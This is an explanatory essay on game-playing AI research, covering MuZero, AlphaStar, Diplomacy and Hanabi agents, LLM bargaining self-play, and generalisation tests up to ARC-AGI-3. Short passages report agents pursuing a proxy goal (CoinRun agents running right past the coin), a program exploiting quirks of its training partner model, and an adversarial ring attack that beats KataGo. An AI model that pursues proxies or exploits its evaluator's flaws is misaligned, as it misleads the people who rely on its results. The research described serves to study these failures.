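AlphaZero was still given the exact rules of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways in which AlphaZero's search used them: to work out the position after each imagined move, to find the legal moves there, and to recognise when the game was over. The paper's program, MuZero, learns a model that does all three.

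The model has three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as the last few Go positions, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third uses a hidden state to estimate which moves are good and what the result is likely to be, much as AlphaZero's network does from a board. MuZero looks ahead by applying the second part repeatedly. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board as long as it leads to the right predictions.

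To train the model, MuZero takes a position from a game it has played and predicts five moves ahead, using the moves that it actually made. The loss extends AlphaZero's:

l = Σ [lʳ(u, r) + lᵛ(z, v) + lᵖ(π, p)] + c‖θ‖², summed over the starting position and the five moves

Here r is the predicted reward and u is the actual reward from the game. Each of the three terms in the brackets measures the gap between a prediction and its target.

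MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. Almost two years earlier, in February 2018, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio had told Quanta Magazine that there was "a huge difference" between a perfect model and a learned one, especially when reality is complex. But in Go, MuZero's learned model performed as well as the real rules even with ten seconds per move, though it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second.

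Bengio's warning fits the Atari results better. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero on 57 Atari video games, with only the screen images as input. Longer searches helped much less than in Go, and beyond about 100 simulations they didn't help. The researchers suspect that the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

MuZero still set a record on Atari. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, its median score across 57 games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best system. It beat R2D2 on 42 of the games. However, scores varied widely between games, and a program can score thousands of per cent at a simple shooting game just because it doesn't tire.

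DeepMind describes MuZero as having no knowledge of the rules, but this is true only of its look-ahead. MuZero still needs a real game to practise in. The game program supplies the list of legal moves whenever MuZero chooses an actual move. It also computes what each move does, returns the result and restarts on request. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. An agent in an office may also have to learn how its world works, but nobody can let it repeat the same working day for ten years.

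### Where less could be removed

MuZero learned almost nothing on three Atari games. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge (the human tester scored 4,753), 0 on Pitfall (human score 6,464) and 0.4 on Venture (human score 1,188). In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to cross a room full of hazards to earn the first points. Random moves almost never get that far, so a beginner gets almost no information from the game's automatic score.

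Go doesn't have this problem. Even two players who move at random will finish a game, and one of them will win. As the program improves, so does the copy of itself that it plays against, which keeps the games close.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why StarCraft II is a harder case. Suppose AlphaStar has learned to fight with ground units. If it then builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, it will lose more often, so it learns by trial and error to avoid aircraft. A well-run air force might be stronger, but AlphaStar would have to carry out thousands of correct steps by luck to discover that.

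DeepMind therefore used recorded human games to train AlphaStar in three ways. AlphaStar first learned to imitate the players. During reinforcement learning, it then received a penalty for departing too far from this imitated play, and sometimes a reward for following a strategy from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of the human games contributed. They measured performance in Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss, and gave a bot that never acts a rating of zero.

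| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for straying | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

Without human games, AlphaStar did worse than the easiest opponent built into StarCraft, which had a rating of 418. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points unless the researchers also kept the program close to human play. These were short runs on one map with one of the three StarCraft races, so they don't prove that learning from scratch is impossible. But the results differ sharply from those in Go, even though both games have fixed rules, an automatic score and a matched opponent.

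The full AlphaStar trained for 44 days and reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players. Training by imitation alone had put it above 84% of them.

OpenAI took a different approach to Dota 2, in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. Its program, OpenAI Five, used no human games, but it did rely on human knowledge. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a reward that the team designed from its own knowledge of the game. The program earned reward for events such as collecting resources as well as for winning, and the team found these extra rewards important for successful training.

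The extra rewards gave OpenAI Five much earlier feedback on whether it was doing well. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions, and reinforcement learning usually counts a distant reward for less than an immediate one. For part of its training, OpenAI Five looked about three minutes ahead. With that setting, at the start of the game, a win 45 minutes away counts for less than a millionth of its full value.

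OpenAI also simplified the game. Its program could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. Berner and colleagues think the program could eventually have done better without the scripts, but they didn't test this. Under these restrictions, the program beat the world champions, team OG, 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Excluding those games, it won 99%.

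Minecraft is less structured than any of these games. It has no opponent and no winner, and it generates a new landscape for each game. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2023, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. To reach a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learned a model of the world from its own experience, but it practised on sequences of events predicted by this model instead of running a tree search before each move.

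People supplied part of the solution here too. A program gave Dreamer a point for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond, so the researchers had in effect written out the route. They also made blocks break faster and let the agent craft a tool with a single action. Dreamer shows that an agent can learn in an open-looking world with no opponent if someone can break the goal into steps that a program can recognise.

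### Was the structure built in?

Marcus objected in January 2018 to DeepMind's claim that its Go programs started from a blank slate. He described intelligence as a function of experience and of built-in algorithms, knowledge and ways of representing information. AlphaGo Zero got its experience from self-play, but its programmers supplied the rest. They gave it the rules, the layout of the board, a tree search and convolutional layers, which let a network recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. To Marcus, the program illustrated "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

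Marcus also predicted that a system able to handle both Atari games and games like Go would probably need more built-in machinery than DeepMind's earlier programs for either kind. The Atari player had no tree search and no rules, while the Go programs had both. MuZero appeared less than two years later and was an almost direct test of this prediction.

He was wrong about knowledge, since MuZero needed less of it than AlphaZero did to play the same board games. He was closer to right about algorithms, because MuZero kept AlphaZero's tree search and added a way to learn a model, which neither of the earlier systems had. Schrittwieser and colleagues also adjusted MuZero by hand for each kind of game. For chess, they used their knowledge of the rules and gave it the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws correctly.

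The search also mattered. When the researchers replaced it with a standard method of trial and error in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. But search alone isn't enough. Plaat dates this kind of tree search to 2006, and Go programs used it for ten years without beating a world champion.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played at a very high level without tree search. This fits Marcus's broader view that different tasks need different built-in machinery, but it also shows how hard his view is to refute. He counts even the number of layers in a network as innate, and by that standard every program has innate structure. It is more useful to ask how much of that structure people have to redesign for each new task. That amount shrank from AlphaGo to MuZero but never reached zero.

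Marcus also objected that AlphaZero would need new training to play Go on a smaller board or to lose on purpose, while a person who knows Go can do either without it. MuZero still had this limitation, because Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it separately for every game. A copy that had mastered chess had no training on Pac-Man.

### Which of the five features could go

The matched opponent is the clearest example of a feature that agents can do without, since the Atari games and Dreamer's Minecraft task have no opponent, but it may still be necessary for learning to win at Go. Even when a game has an opponent, a copy of the agent isn't always the best one to train against. Self-play in StarCraft can cycle through strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors, so DeepMind trained extra agents to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole group. In the short test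 runs, adding these extra agents raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

The evidence on whether agents need fixed rules is more limited. MuZero didn't need to be given the rules for its look-ahead, but its games still had rules, which never changed. OpenAI Five had to handle some changes, because Dota 2's publisher sometimes altered the game and OpenAI kept adding parts the program hadn't played. Engineers adapted the network more than twenty times in ten months so it could keep training without losing its skill. A new network, trained only on the final version with about a fifth as much computation, later won over 98% of its games against the old one. So rules can change between training runs if engineers help, but nobody in these experiments changed them during a game.

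Every experiment kept a closed set of moves defined by people, though some sets were much larger than others. Atari has 18 actions, AlphaZero's chess network chooses among 4,672 moves, OpenAI Five had between 8,000 and 80,000 options at a typical moment, and AlphaStar had about 10²⁶. The systems could evidently handle very large sets.

These systems could learn from less practice, but they still needed a lot of it. A second version of MuZero learned more from its past play by reanalyzing it with its latest network. It needed a hundredth as many Atari frames as the first, or about 39 days of play per game, and its median human-normalized score was still 731%. OpenAI instead relied on enormous amounts of practice. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to solve any two-team, zero-sum environment, as long as hundreds of thousands of copies of it can run at once.

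Every system had an automatic score. People chose what earned points for OpenAI Five and Dreamer, but a program awarded the points, so no one had to watch the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the score gave a beginner no information, MuZero learned nothing. The systems that got past this problem used human examples or a more detailed score, both of which came from people who already knew how to play.

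## Removing the two-player contest: Diplomacy, Hanabi and negotiation

Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 are all contests between two sides. Such contests dominate research on game-playing AI and are easier to analyse mathematically, but they leave no room for alliances or negotiation, as *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* points out. Researchers can test whether the two-sided contest was essential by keeping exact rules and an automatic score and changing only how the players' interests relate. The board game Diplomacy allows an unusually clean test because people play it on the same map with either two players or seven.

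### One map, two players or seven

In the full game of Diplomacy, each player runs a European power on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Everyone starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and whoever controls 18 centres wins. On each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water, or support another unit's order, including a rival's. Equal forces block each other, so an attack usually needs support, and players can rarely make progress without a temporary ally.

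If the surviving players agree to a draw, each one's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Four survivors with 10, 10, 8 and 6 centres would score 33%, 33%, 21% and 12%. The scores always add up to 100%, so the average across all seven players is 14.3%. Diplomacy is therefore still zero-sum, but von Neumann's guarantee doesn't cover it because it has more than two players.

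*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained on a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. DORA learned by self-play, with no human games and no extra rewards. Its training resembles AlphaZero's, but a player may have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a turn, far too many to examine. One neural network therefore proposes a short list of combinations for each player, and a search approximates an equilibrium among them, using a second network to judge the resulting positions. DORA also tries random changes to the orders of neighbouring units and adds the best new combination to the list if it improves on the equilibrium.

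The two-player version pits France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria, and its average score over both sides was 78% after a correction for luck. But an adversary that the researchers trained specifically against DORA won about 86% of its games, even when DORA also searched for better orders during play.

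For the seven-player game, the researchers compared DORA with two programs that had learned from people. DipNet only imitates human players. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presented SearchBot, which learned to imitate the better players in 46,148 online games and also searches for better moves each turn. SearchBot had already scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games with people and ranked 17th of 901 players on a Diplomacy website.

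| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on the run |

A lone DORA scored slightly below average among SearchBots. It beat the average among the weaker DipNets, but a lone SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents. DORA wasn't simply a poor player, because a lone SearchBot almost always lost against six DORAs. DORA evidently learned to play well with its own copies in ways that excluded other agents, even a DORA from a separate training run.

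For example, under the rules on support, an order to support an attack on Munich is useless if the ally attacks Berlin. As with the two cars on the narrow road, either choice may be good, but the allies have to make the same one. The huge number of possible orders can't be the main explanation, because DORA handled it in the two-player game.

### A penalty for straying from human play

Imitation has the opposite weakness. A network that copies human moves is easy for people to play with, but in games that need long plans it is usually weaker than the people it copies. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with search in a method called piKL. The agent tries to maximise

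U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)], summed over all moves a

Here π stands for the agent's probabilities for its moves, u for the score it expects, and τ for the probabilities in a model that imitates people. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the agent plays exactly like the human model, and it grows as the agent favours moves that people rarely make. λ sets the price of each unit of divergence. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best choice is

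π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score of move a. Suppose the human model gives a familiar move 80% and an unusual one 20%, and the search expects the unusual move to score 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the agent still plays the familiar move 78% of the time. With λ at 0.1 the figure drops to 60%, and with λ at 0.01 the agent almost always plays the unusual move. Now suppose that people would choose the unusual move only once in a million times. At λ = 0.1, it would need a lead of about 1.36 to become as likely as the familiar move, and that is more than the whole difference between winning the game and getting nothing. So the agent is free to pick the better of two moves that people might make, but it will practically never play one that would baffle them.

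In Diplomacy, the other players' behaviour isn't fixed, so piKL adds the penalty to hedge, the averaging procedure that also works for rock-paper-scissors. With the penalty's weight, λ, set to 0.1, Jacob and colleagues' program predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty and also predicted human orders better. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

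Humanlike play therefore wasn't weaker here, and a mild penalty even made it stronger. The researchers saw a related benefit in chess and Go, where tree search guided by a human model predicted people's moves better than the model alone, which makes sense because good players plan ahead.

Bakhtin and colleagues then built piKL into DORA's training. The resulting program, Diplodocus, works as follows:

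1. A network learns to imitate recorded human games. This human model stays fixed from then on.
2. Copies of the program play each other as in DORA, but the search on each turn includes the penalty. It draws each player's λ at random, so that some players stick closely to human habits and others calculate more freely.
3. The program's other networks learn from these games, and the cycle repeats.
4. In a real game, Diplodocus assumes that its rivals vary in the same way, but it picks its own orders with a small λ.

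Games between programs help separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of human data in general. Against a mixed group of opponents, DORA scored 13%. A version that started with networks trained on human games, then learned by self-play without the penalty, scored 15%. Two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. All four programs used the same network design. Starting from humanlike play was apparently not enough, because further self-play moved the program away from human habits.

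The researchers also held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew a program was playing but not which player it was. Each program played 50 games. BRBot, one of the other programs, had learned to do as well as possible against a model that imitates people. The ranks are by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

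| Program | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the range of λ they trained with. Their scores have a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the researchers don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people or even clearly better than BRBot. The gap between these programs and DORA is less likely to be due to chance. BRBot's result suggests that much of the improvement came from practising with some model of people, and the particular method mattered less. Three expert players looked at the games without knowing which program was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

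### Cicero adds conversation

Diplomacy players normally spend much of the game talking, and their promises aren't binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, the first AI agent to reach human level in this full version of the game. Cicero combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. It infers the other players' beliefs and likely actions from its conversations, uses these inferences to plan its moves, then writes messages that support the plan. For example, if it predicts that Italy will attack Austria, it might offer Italy help and order the supporting move.

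Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Free conversation makes the set of moves open-ended. The rules also give no immediate, automatic score for a persuasive message, which helps a player only if another player acts on it. Cicero's language model had learned English from human text, so Cicero didn't have to invent a language. Its developers also kept it close to models trained on human data, which Liao and colleagues describe as a common way to stop self-play from distorting a system's language.

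### Partners with the same goal

Diplomacy mixes alliance with rivalry, so it can't be used to test whether strangers would still be a problem if nobody had a reason to betray anyone. Hanabi is a card game that can be used to test this, because all players share one score. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so only their partner can see them. The pair try to play cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each hint about a colour or number uses one of a limited supply of tokens, and three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

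Hints are scarce, so good players read more into them than the literal words. "This card is red" may mean "play it now" in one group and "don't throw it away" in another. Two copies of a program can agree on any such code during training. *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* describes a family of programs called Ataraxos that achieved state-of-the-art results in Hanabi and in two-player Stratego, which is purely competitive. Shared goals therefore don't prevent strong play, but difficulty arises when a program's partner uses a different code.

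Other-play, the relabelling method from the lever game, removes part of this difficulty by shuffling Hanabi's five colours for one of the two partners. A code such as "red means play your oldest card" then stops working. "Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination reports that, in preliminary tests, its program scored higher with people than ordinary self-play programs did. But shuffling colours doesn't help partners agree on whether a hint means "play" or "keep", because those two meanings aren't interchangeable.

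In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model to imitate human players, using about 240,000 two-player games collected from a website. They used piKL to create stronger versions of this model, which stood in for players of different skill, and trained a partner for them with a penalty for unusual moves. During play, the program, called piKL3, also searches ahead to avoid serious mistakes in situations that didn't come up in training.

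The researchers compared piKL3 with a simpler program that had learned, without a penalty, to partner the plain imitation model. They recruited 56 testers, from newcomers to experts, and paired each with both programs and with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. None of the pairs could discuss strategy beforehand.

| Partner | Average with all 56 testers | Average with the 14 expert testers |
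|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.5 | 23.1 |
| Simpler program | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| piKL3 | 17.2 | 19.3 |

Human experts did very well with one another and rather badly with everyone else. Hu and colleagues think this is because the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. Both programs did better than the experts across the whole group, but the standard errors are between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so the lead is less certain than it looks from the averages. When experts played repeatedly with both programs in a follow-up, piKL3 averaged 22.2 points and the simpler program 21.2, a difference that could also be due to chance (p = 0.097).

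A model of people is useful but imperfect. The simpler program scored 23.2 with the imitation model it had trained with, far more than with the testers. It had probably learned to exploit quirks of the model that real people don't have. Still, programs that learned Hanabi without human data scored only about 16 with a similar imitation model, according to Hu and colleagues. They say the main limitation of their own method is that it needs so many human games.

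But human data may not always be necessary. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and have to divide the work without getting in each other's way. Hu and colleagues cite it as another case in which ordinary self-play produced poor partners for people. In 2019, Micah Carroll and others addressed this with the approach behind the simpler Hanabi program, training one program to imitate people and then training a partner for it. Other researchers instead generated a varied group of artificial players and trained one program to work with all of them. According to *Student of Games*, a paper on a general method for playing games, work of this type has produced agents that play Overcooked well with people without using human data.

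Variety may be enough in a kitchen because there are few sensible ways to carry an onion to a pot, and a varied group can include most of them. There are far more ways to give meaning to a hint, let alone a sentence. So an agent may not always need records of people to cooperate with them, but the need seems to grow with the number of arbitrary conventions.

### Language models that bargain with themselves

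A language model has already learned a lot about how people talk before it plays its first game. Liao and colleagues tested whether this makes self-play useful for cooperation, using the bargaining task Deal or No Deal. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls, and each knows only their own values for the items. They talk, then each privately submits a list of the items they want. If the lists are compatible, each player gets the value of their items; otherwise both get nothing.

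The researchers changed the players' goals without changing these rules. If the items are worth X to one player and Y to the other, the first player's reward is

R = X + wY

With w = 1 the players share a single score, with w = 0 each is scored only on their own items, and with w = −1 the game is zero-sum. In each of up to ten rounds of training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself, and the researchers then trained it to imitate its side of the conversations that earned above-average rewards.

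| Goal | Score with a copy, before and after | Score with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (w = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Semi-competitive (w = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Strictly competitive (w = −1) | Always averages 0 | No full test |

The maximum score in a single game is 19 for the cooperative goal and 10 for the other two. Under strict competition, two copies' scores always sum to zero, so the researchers tested the strictly competitive version against GPT-4 and found no significant improvement. In preliminary games with people, this version failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time.

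Self-play thus failed in the one setting where it has a theoretical guarantee, but that guarantee is easy to meet in this game. Under strict competition, a player can claim every item. If the opponent claims anything, the lists clash and both players get zero; otherwise, the player claiming everything gets it all. This strategy never loses, and in a balanced game no strategy can guarantee more than zero. Any deal that benefits one player hurts the other, so two good players have little reason to agree, and a low rate of agreement is not in itself a sign of bad play.

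The model instead learned to submit the list of items that its *opponent* should receive. Suppose two players agree that one will take the books and the other the hats. If both are copies of the model and reverse their lists, the lists still fit together, but if only one player does so, both ask for the same items and the deal fails. The model had learned a private convention, much like DORA's, in a contest that is supposed to be free of that problem.

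The training method helps to explain this. Under strict competition, so few games produced a positive score that the researchers also kept games ending in a valid deal worth zero, which rewarded agreement for its own sake. Training a model to imitate its best games also isn't one of the averaging procedures that lead to an equilibrium. The experiment is therefore consistent with the minimax theorem, but it shows that a zero-sum goal is not enough when the training method doesn't meet the theorem's other conditions.

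The gains in the cooperative and semi-competitive games need a similar qualification. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a deal with a copy of itself in only 6.8% of games, often failing because it invented items or broke the format. After training on the semi-competitive goal, it reached a deal in 96.4% of games with its copy and 76.5% of games with people. Among the games with people that ended in a deal, however, scores did not rise with training. Self-play taught the model to follow the rules and finish the task, but did not noticeably improve its bargaining.

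### How much does human text supply?

Pretraining gave these models one very large convention, English. It also gave stronger models a reasonable idea of how to bargain. Without any training on the task, GPT-4 scored 8.8 in the cooperative game when playing with a copy of itself, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.7. Self-play needs some early successes to build on, and here those had to come from pretraining. Two openly available models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, succeeded too rarely for self-play to start.

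Liao and colleagues suggest that a language model may also benefit from playing against its copy because it has learned from text by many different people, so the game may resemble practice with a varied group. The artificial players in Overcooked offered similar variety, but here it would come from people. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly.

Human text is less useful when a convention is specific to one task. In the light-signal game, for example, two leading models gave the same light opposite meanings. The Hanabi testers, who were all human, had the same trouble. Diplodocus and piKL3 needed records of the game they were going to play, and nobody has shown that general text could have replaced those records.

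It is also unclear how long conventions from pretraining survive further self-play. Earlier negotiation models, much smaller than GPT-3.5, drifted from understandable language as they trained against themselves. GPT-3.5 didn't, but it had only ten rounds of self-play, and its cooperative score with people began to fall before the tenth. Newer self-play projects such as SPIRAL train language models on zero-sum games, where drift from human conventions would be harder to notice.

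## How agents fare in games they have not met

Someone who has played many card games usually picks up a new one faster than a beginner would. If practice in structured worlds builds general ability, programs should show a similar advantage in games that are new to them. AlphaZero doesn't, and Scientific American describes it as brittle because it can't cope with any game it hasn't learned. But AlphaZero was trained on one game at a time, so its training didn't reward broader ability. Researchers have since tried to train agents that do better, and have tested them on anything from a new level to a new kind of game.

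### New levels of the same game

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun in 2018 to measure how well an agent plays levels it has not practised. In this simple platform game, a character runs and jumps past monsters and gaps to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train an agent on one set and test it on another.

In one experiment, some agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 game levels, and one agent had an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so an agent with only 100 levels replayed each of them thousands of times. Agents with fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000. The agent with the unlimited supply saw about two million levels once each and did best on new ones.

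Cobbe and others then made Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, and got similar results. Depending on the game, an agent needed as many as 10,000 training levels before it played unseen levels about as well as familiar ones. The drawback of easy repetition is that an agent that can replay the same few levels millions of times can memorise what to press in each, and it earns the same reward as one that has learned to jump over gaps.

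Training on thousands of levels doesn't prepare an agent for a change in something that was the same in all of them. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues later moved it, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which during training worked as well as learning to fetch the coin.

Go programs have a similar weakness, although they have played millions of games. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. It let KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur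 player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

The rules of Go were unchanged, but KataGo had met positions that good players, including its own copies, hardly ever produce. Its developers added such positions to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others, which were repeated rounds of training against new adversaries and a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attack, but none withstood a new adversary trained to beat the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked were variations on the same ring-based attack.

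Self-play therefore didn't give KataGo full mastery even of Go. But that is weak evidence that self-play teaches nothing general, since a person who plays badly against one strange opening still knows how to play.

### Practice across millions of tasks

An obvious remedy for the problem seen in CoinRun is to vary everything. DeepMind tried this in 2021 with XLand, which generates three-dimensional worlds with different landscapes, objects, goals and numbers of players. An agent might have to hold a yellow ball in one game and stay out of a rival's sight in another. Each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps, playing about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

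DeepMind kept some tasks out of training, including versions of capture the flag and hide and seek. The agents scored above zero on every generated test task except a handful that people couldn't do either. That is a modest standard, because an agent could meet it without playing well. But these agents had no human examples to learn from, and a Go program couldn't play hide and seek at all.

In 2023, DeepMind presented AdA, an agent whose tasks had hidden rules, for example that two objects turn into a third when they touch. It got several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones. It had to discover the rules by experimenting and use them on the next attempt. The task generator could produce more than 10^40 tasks. On new tasks that the researchers had written by hand, AdA improved within minutes, about as quickly as human players.

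Both projects chose training tasks to suit the agent's current skill, neither too hard nor too easy. In self-play, a matched opponent provides the right level of difficulty, so a well-chosen supply of tasks can apparently replace the opponent. The other four features remained. AdA's new tasks were also set in the same kind of world as its training tasks, with the same physics and controls, so its speed is evidence of general ability within XLand but little evidence of ability outside it.

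DeepMind's SIMA project works with commercial games instead. The original SIMA, from 2024, learned mainly by imitating recordings of people following instructions such as "chop down the tree". An agent trained on every game but one did nearly as well in the missing game, on average, as an agent trained only on that game. SIMA 2, from 2025, uses Google's Gemini model. According to Google DeepMind (2026), it sees only what a player would see on the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's code. The company claims "human-like play" in games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim.

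SIMA 2 can also act in games that were not part of its training. DeepMind tried it in the Viking survival game ASKA and in a research version of Minecraft. This achievement differs from AdA's because a person tells SIMA 2 what to do, so it doesn't have to work out the aim of the game, which is often the hard part of a game without instructions. Gemini has also learned from text what a tree is and what an axe is for.

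### Puzzle games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, publishes ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games that agents have not met. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), earlier tests in the series involved finding the rule behind a few pairs of pictures, while the new one has 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. There is no text and no stated goal, so the player has to discover both the rules and what counts as winning.

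The designers tried to rule out help from prior knowledge. The games use no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on basic ideas, such as the idea that objects persist, collide and fall. The games also had to differ from existing video games and from one another. To check whether two games differed enough, the team asked whether a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

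ARC-AGI-3 keeps three of the five features: fixed rules, a closed set of moves, and a score computed by a program. It has no matched opponent. The biggest change is the loss of easy repetition, because every action on a first attempt counts. Random play doesn't help much either, since the team's standard was that random moves should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from the easy opening levels. An agent therefore gets almost no feedback from the score until it has understood the level, the same problem that left MuZero with zero points in Montezuma's Revenge.

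The scoring rewards efficiency. If a person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. ARC Prize stops the run beyond five times. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15. An agent that matched people on the first level of every such game and finished no other levels would score 6.7%.

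The human standard is less demanding than "humans solve 100%" suggests. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. Every game was therefore solved by someone on a first attempt, but many people failed. The value of h comes from a middling performer among those who completed the level, for example the third best of five.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%, under an earlier scoring rule that compared agents with the second-best person. In the revised paper from April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%. The ranking matters little when scores are this low. An agent could get 0.50% by finishing only the first level of each five-level game, using three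 to four times as many actions as a person.

In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, gave two reasons for these failures. The models had trained heavily on coding, he said, and they tended to mistake an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Battleships or Pac-Man, and then stick to that idea. He also noted that ARC Prize gave them no outside help.

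The software around a model, called a harness, can greatly affect its score. The harness shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. Researchers built harnesses with a few of the public games in mind, and ARC Prize tried them on others. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. So the model could read the grid and use the controls, but the strategy that people had built into the harness didn't carry over.

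*DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games, replacing the grid with short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then cleared every level of all five. The paper calls the comparison crude, since it couldn't reproduce puzzles whose logic is spatial, and the public games are easier than the private ones that determine official scores. Even so, the result suggests that much of the early failure came from difficulty working out rules from a picture, and less of it from difficulty working out rules in general. This needn't contradict the Duke result, because a model may see a grid well enough to carry out a strategy it has been given, but not well enough to come up with one.

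### A hundred games from the app stores

ARC-AGI-3's games are deliberately unlike anything people play. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead started from popular games, arguing that people design games as small-scale practice for the skills they need in life. They filtered about 7,500 entries from the charts of Apple's App Store and the PC game shop Steam down to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each from a description, and people then played it and asked for corrections. A new game took about half an hour to make. Volunteers rated the similarity between the copies' mechanics and the originals' at 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games.

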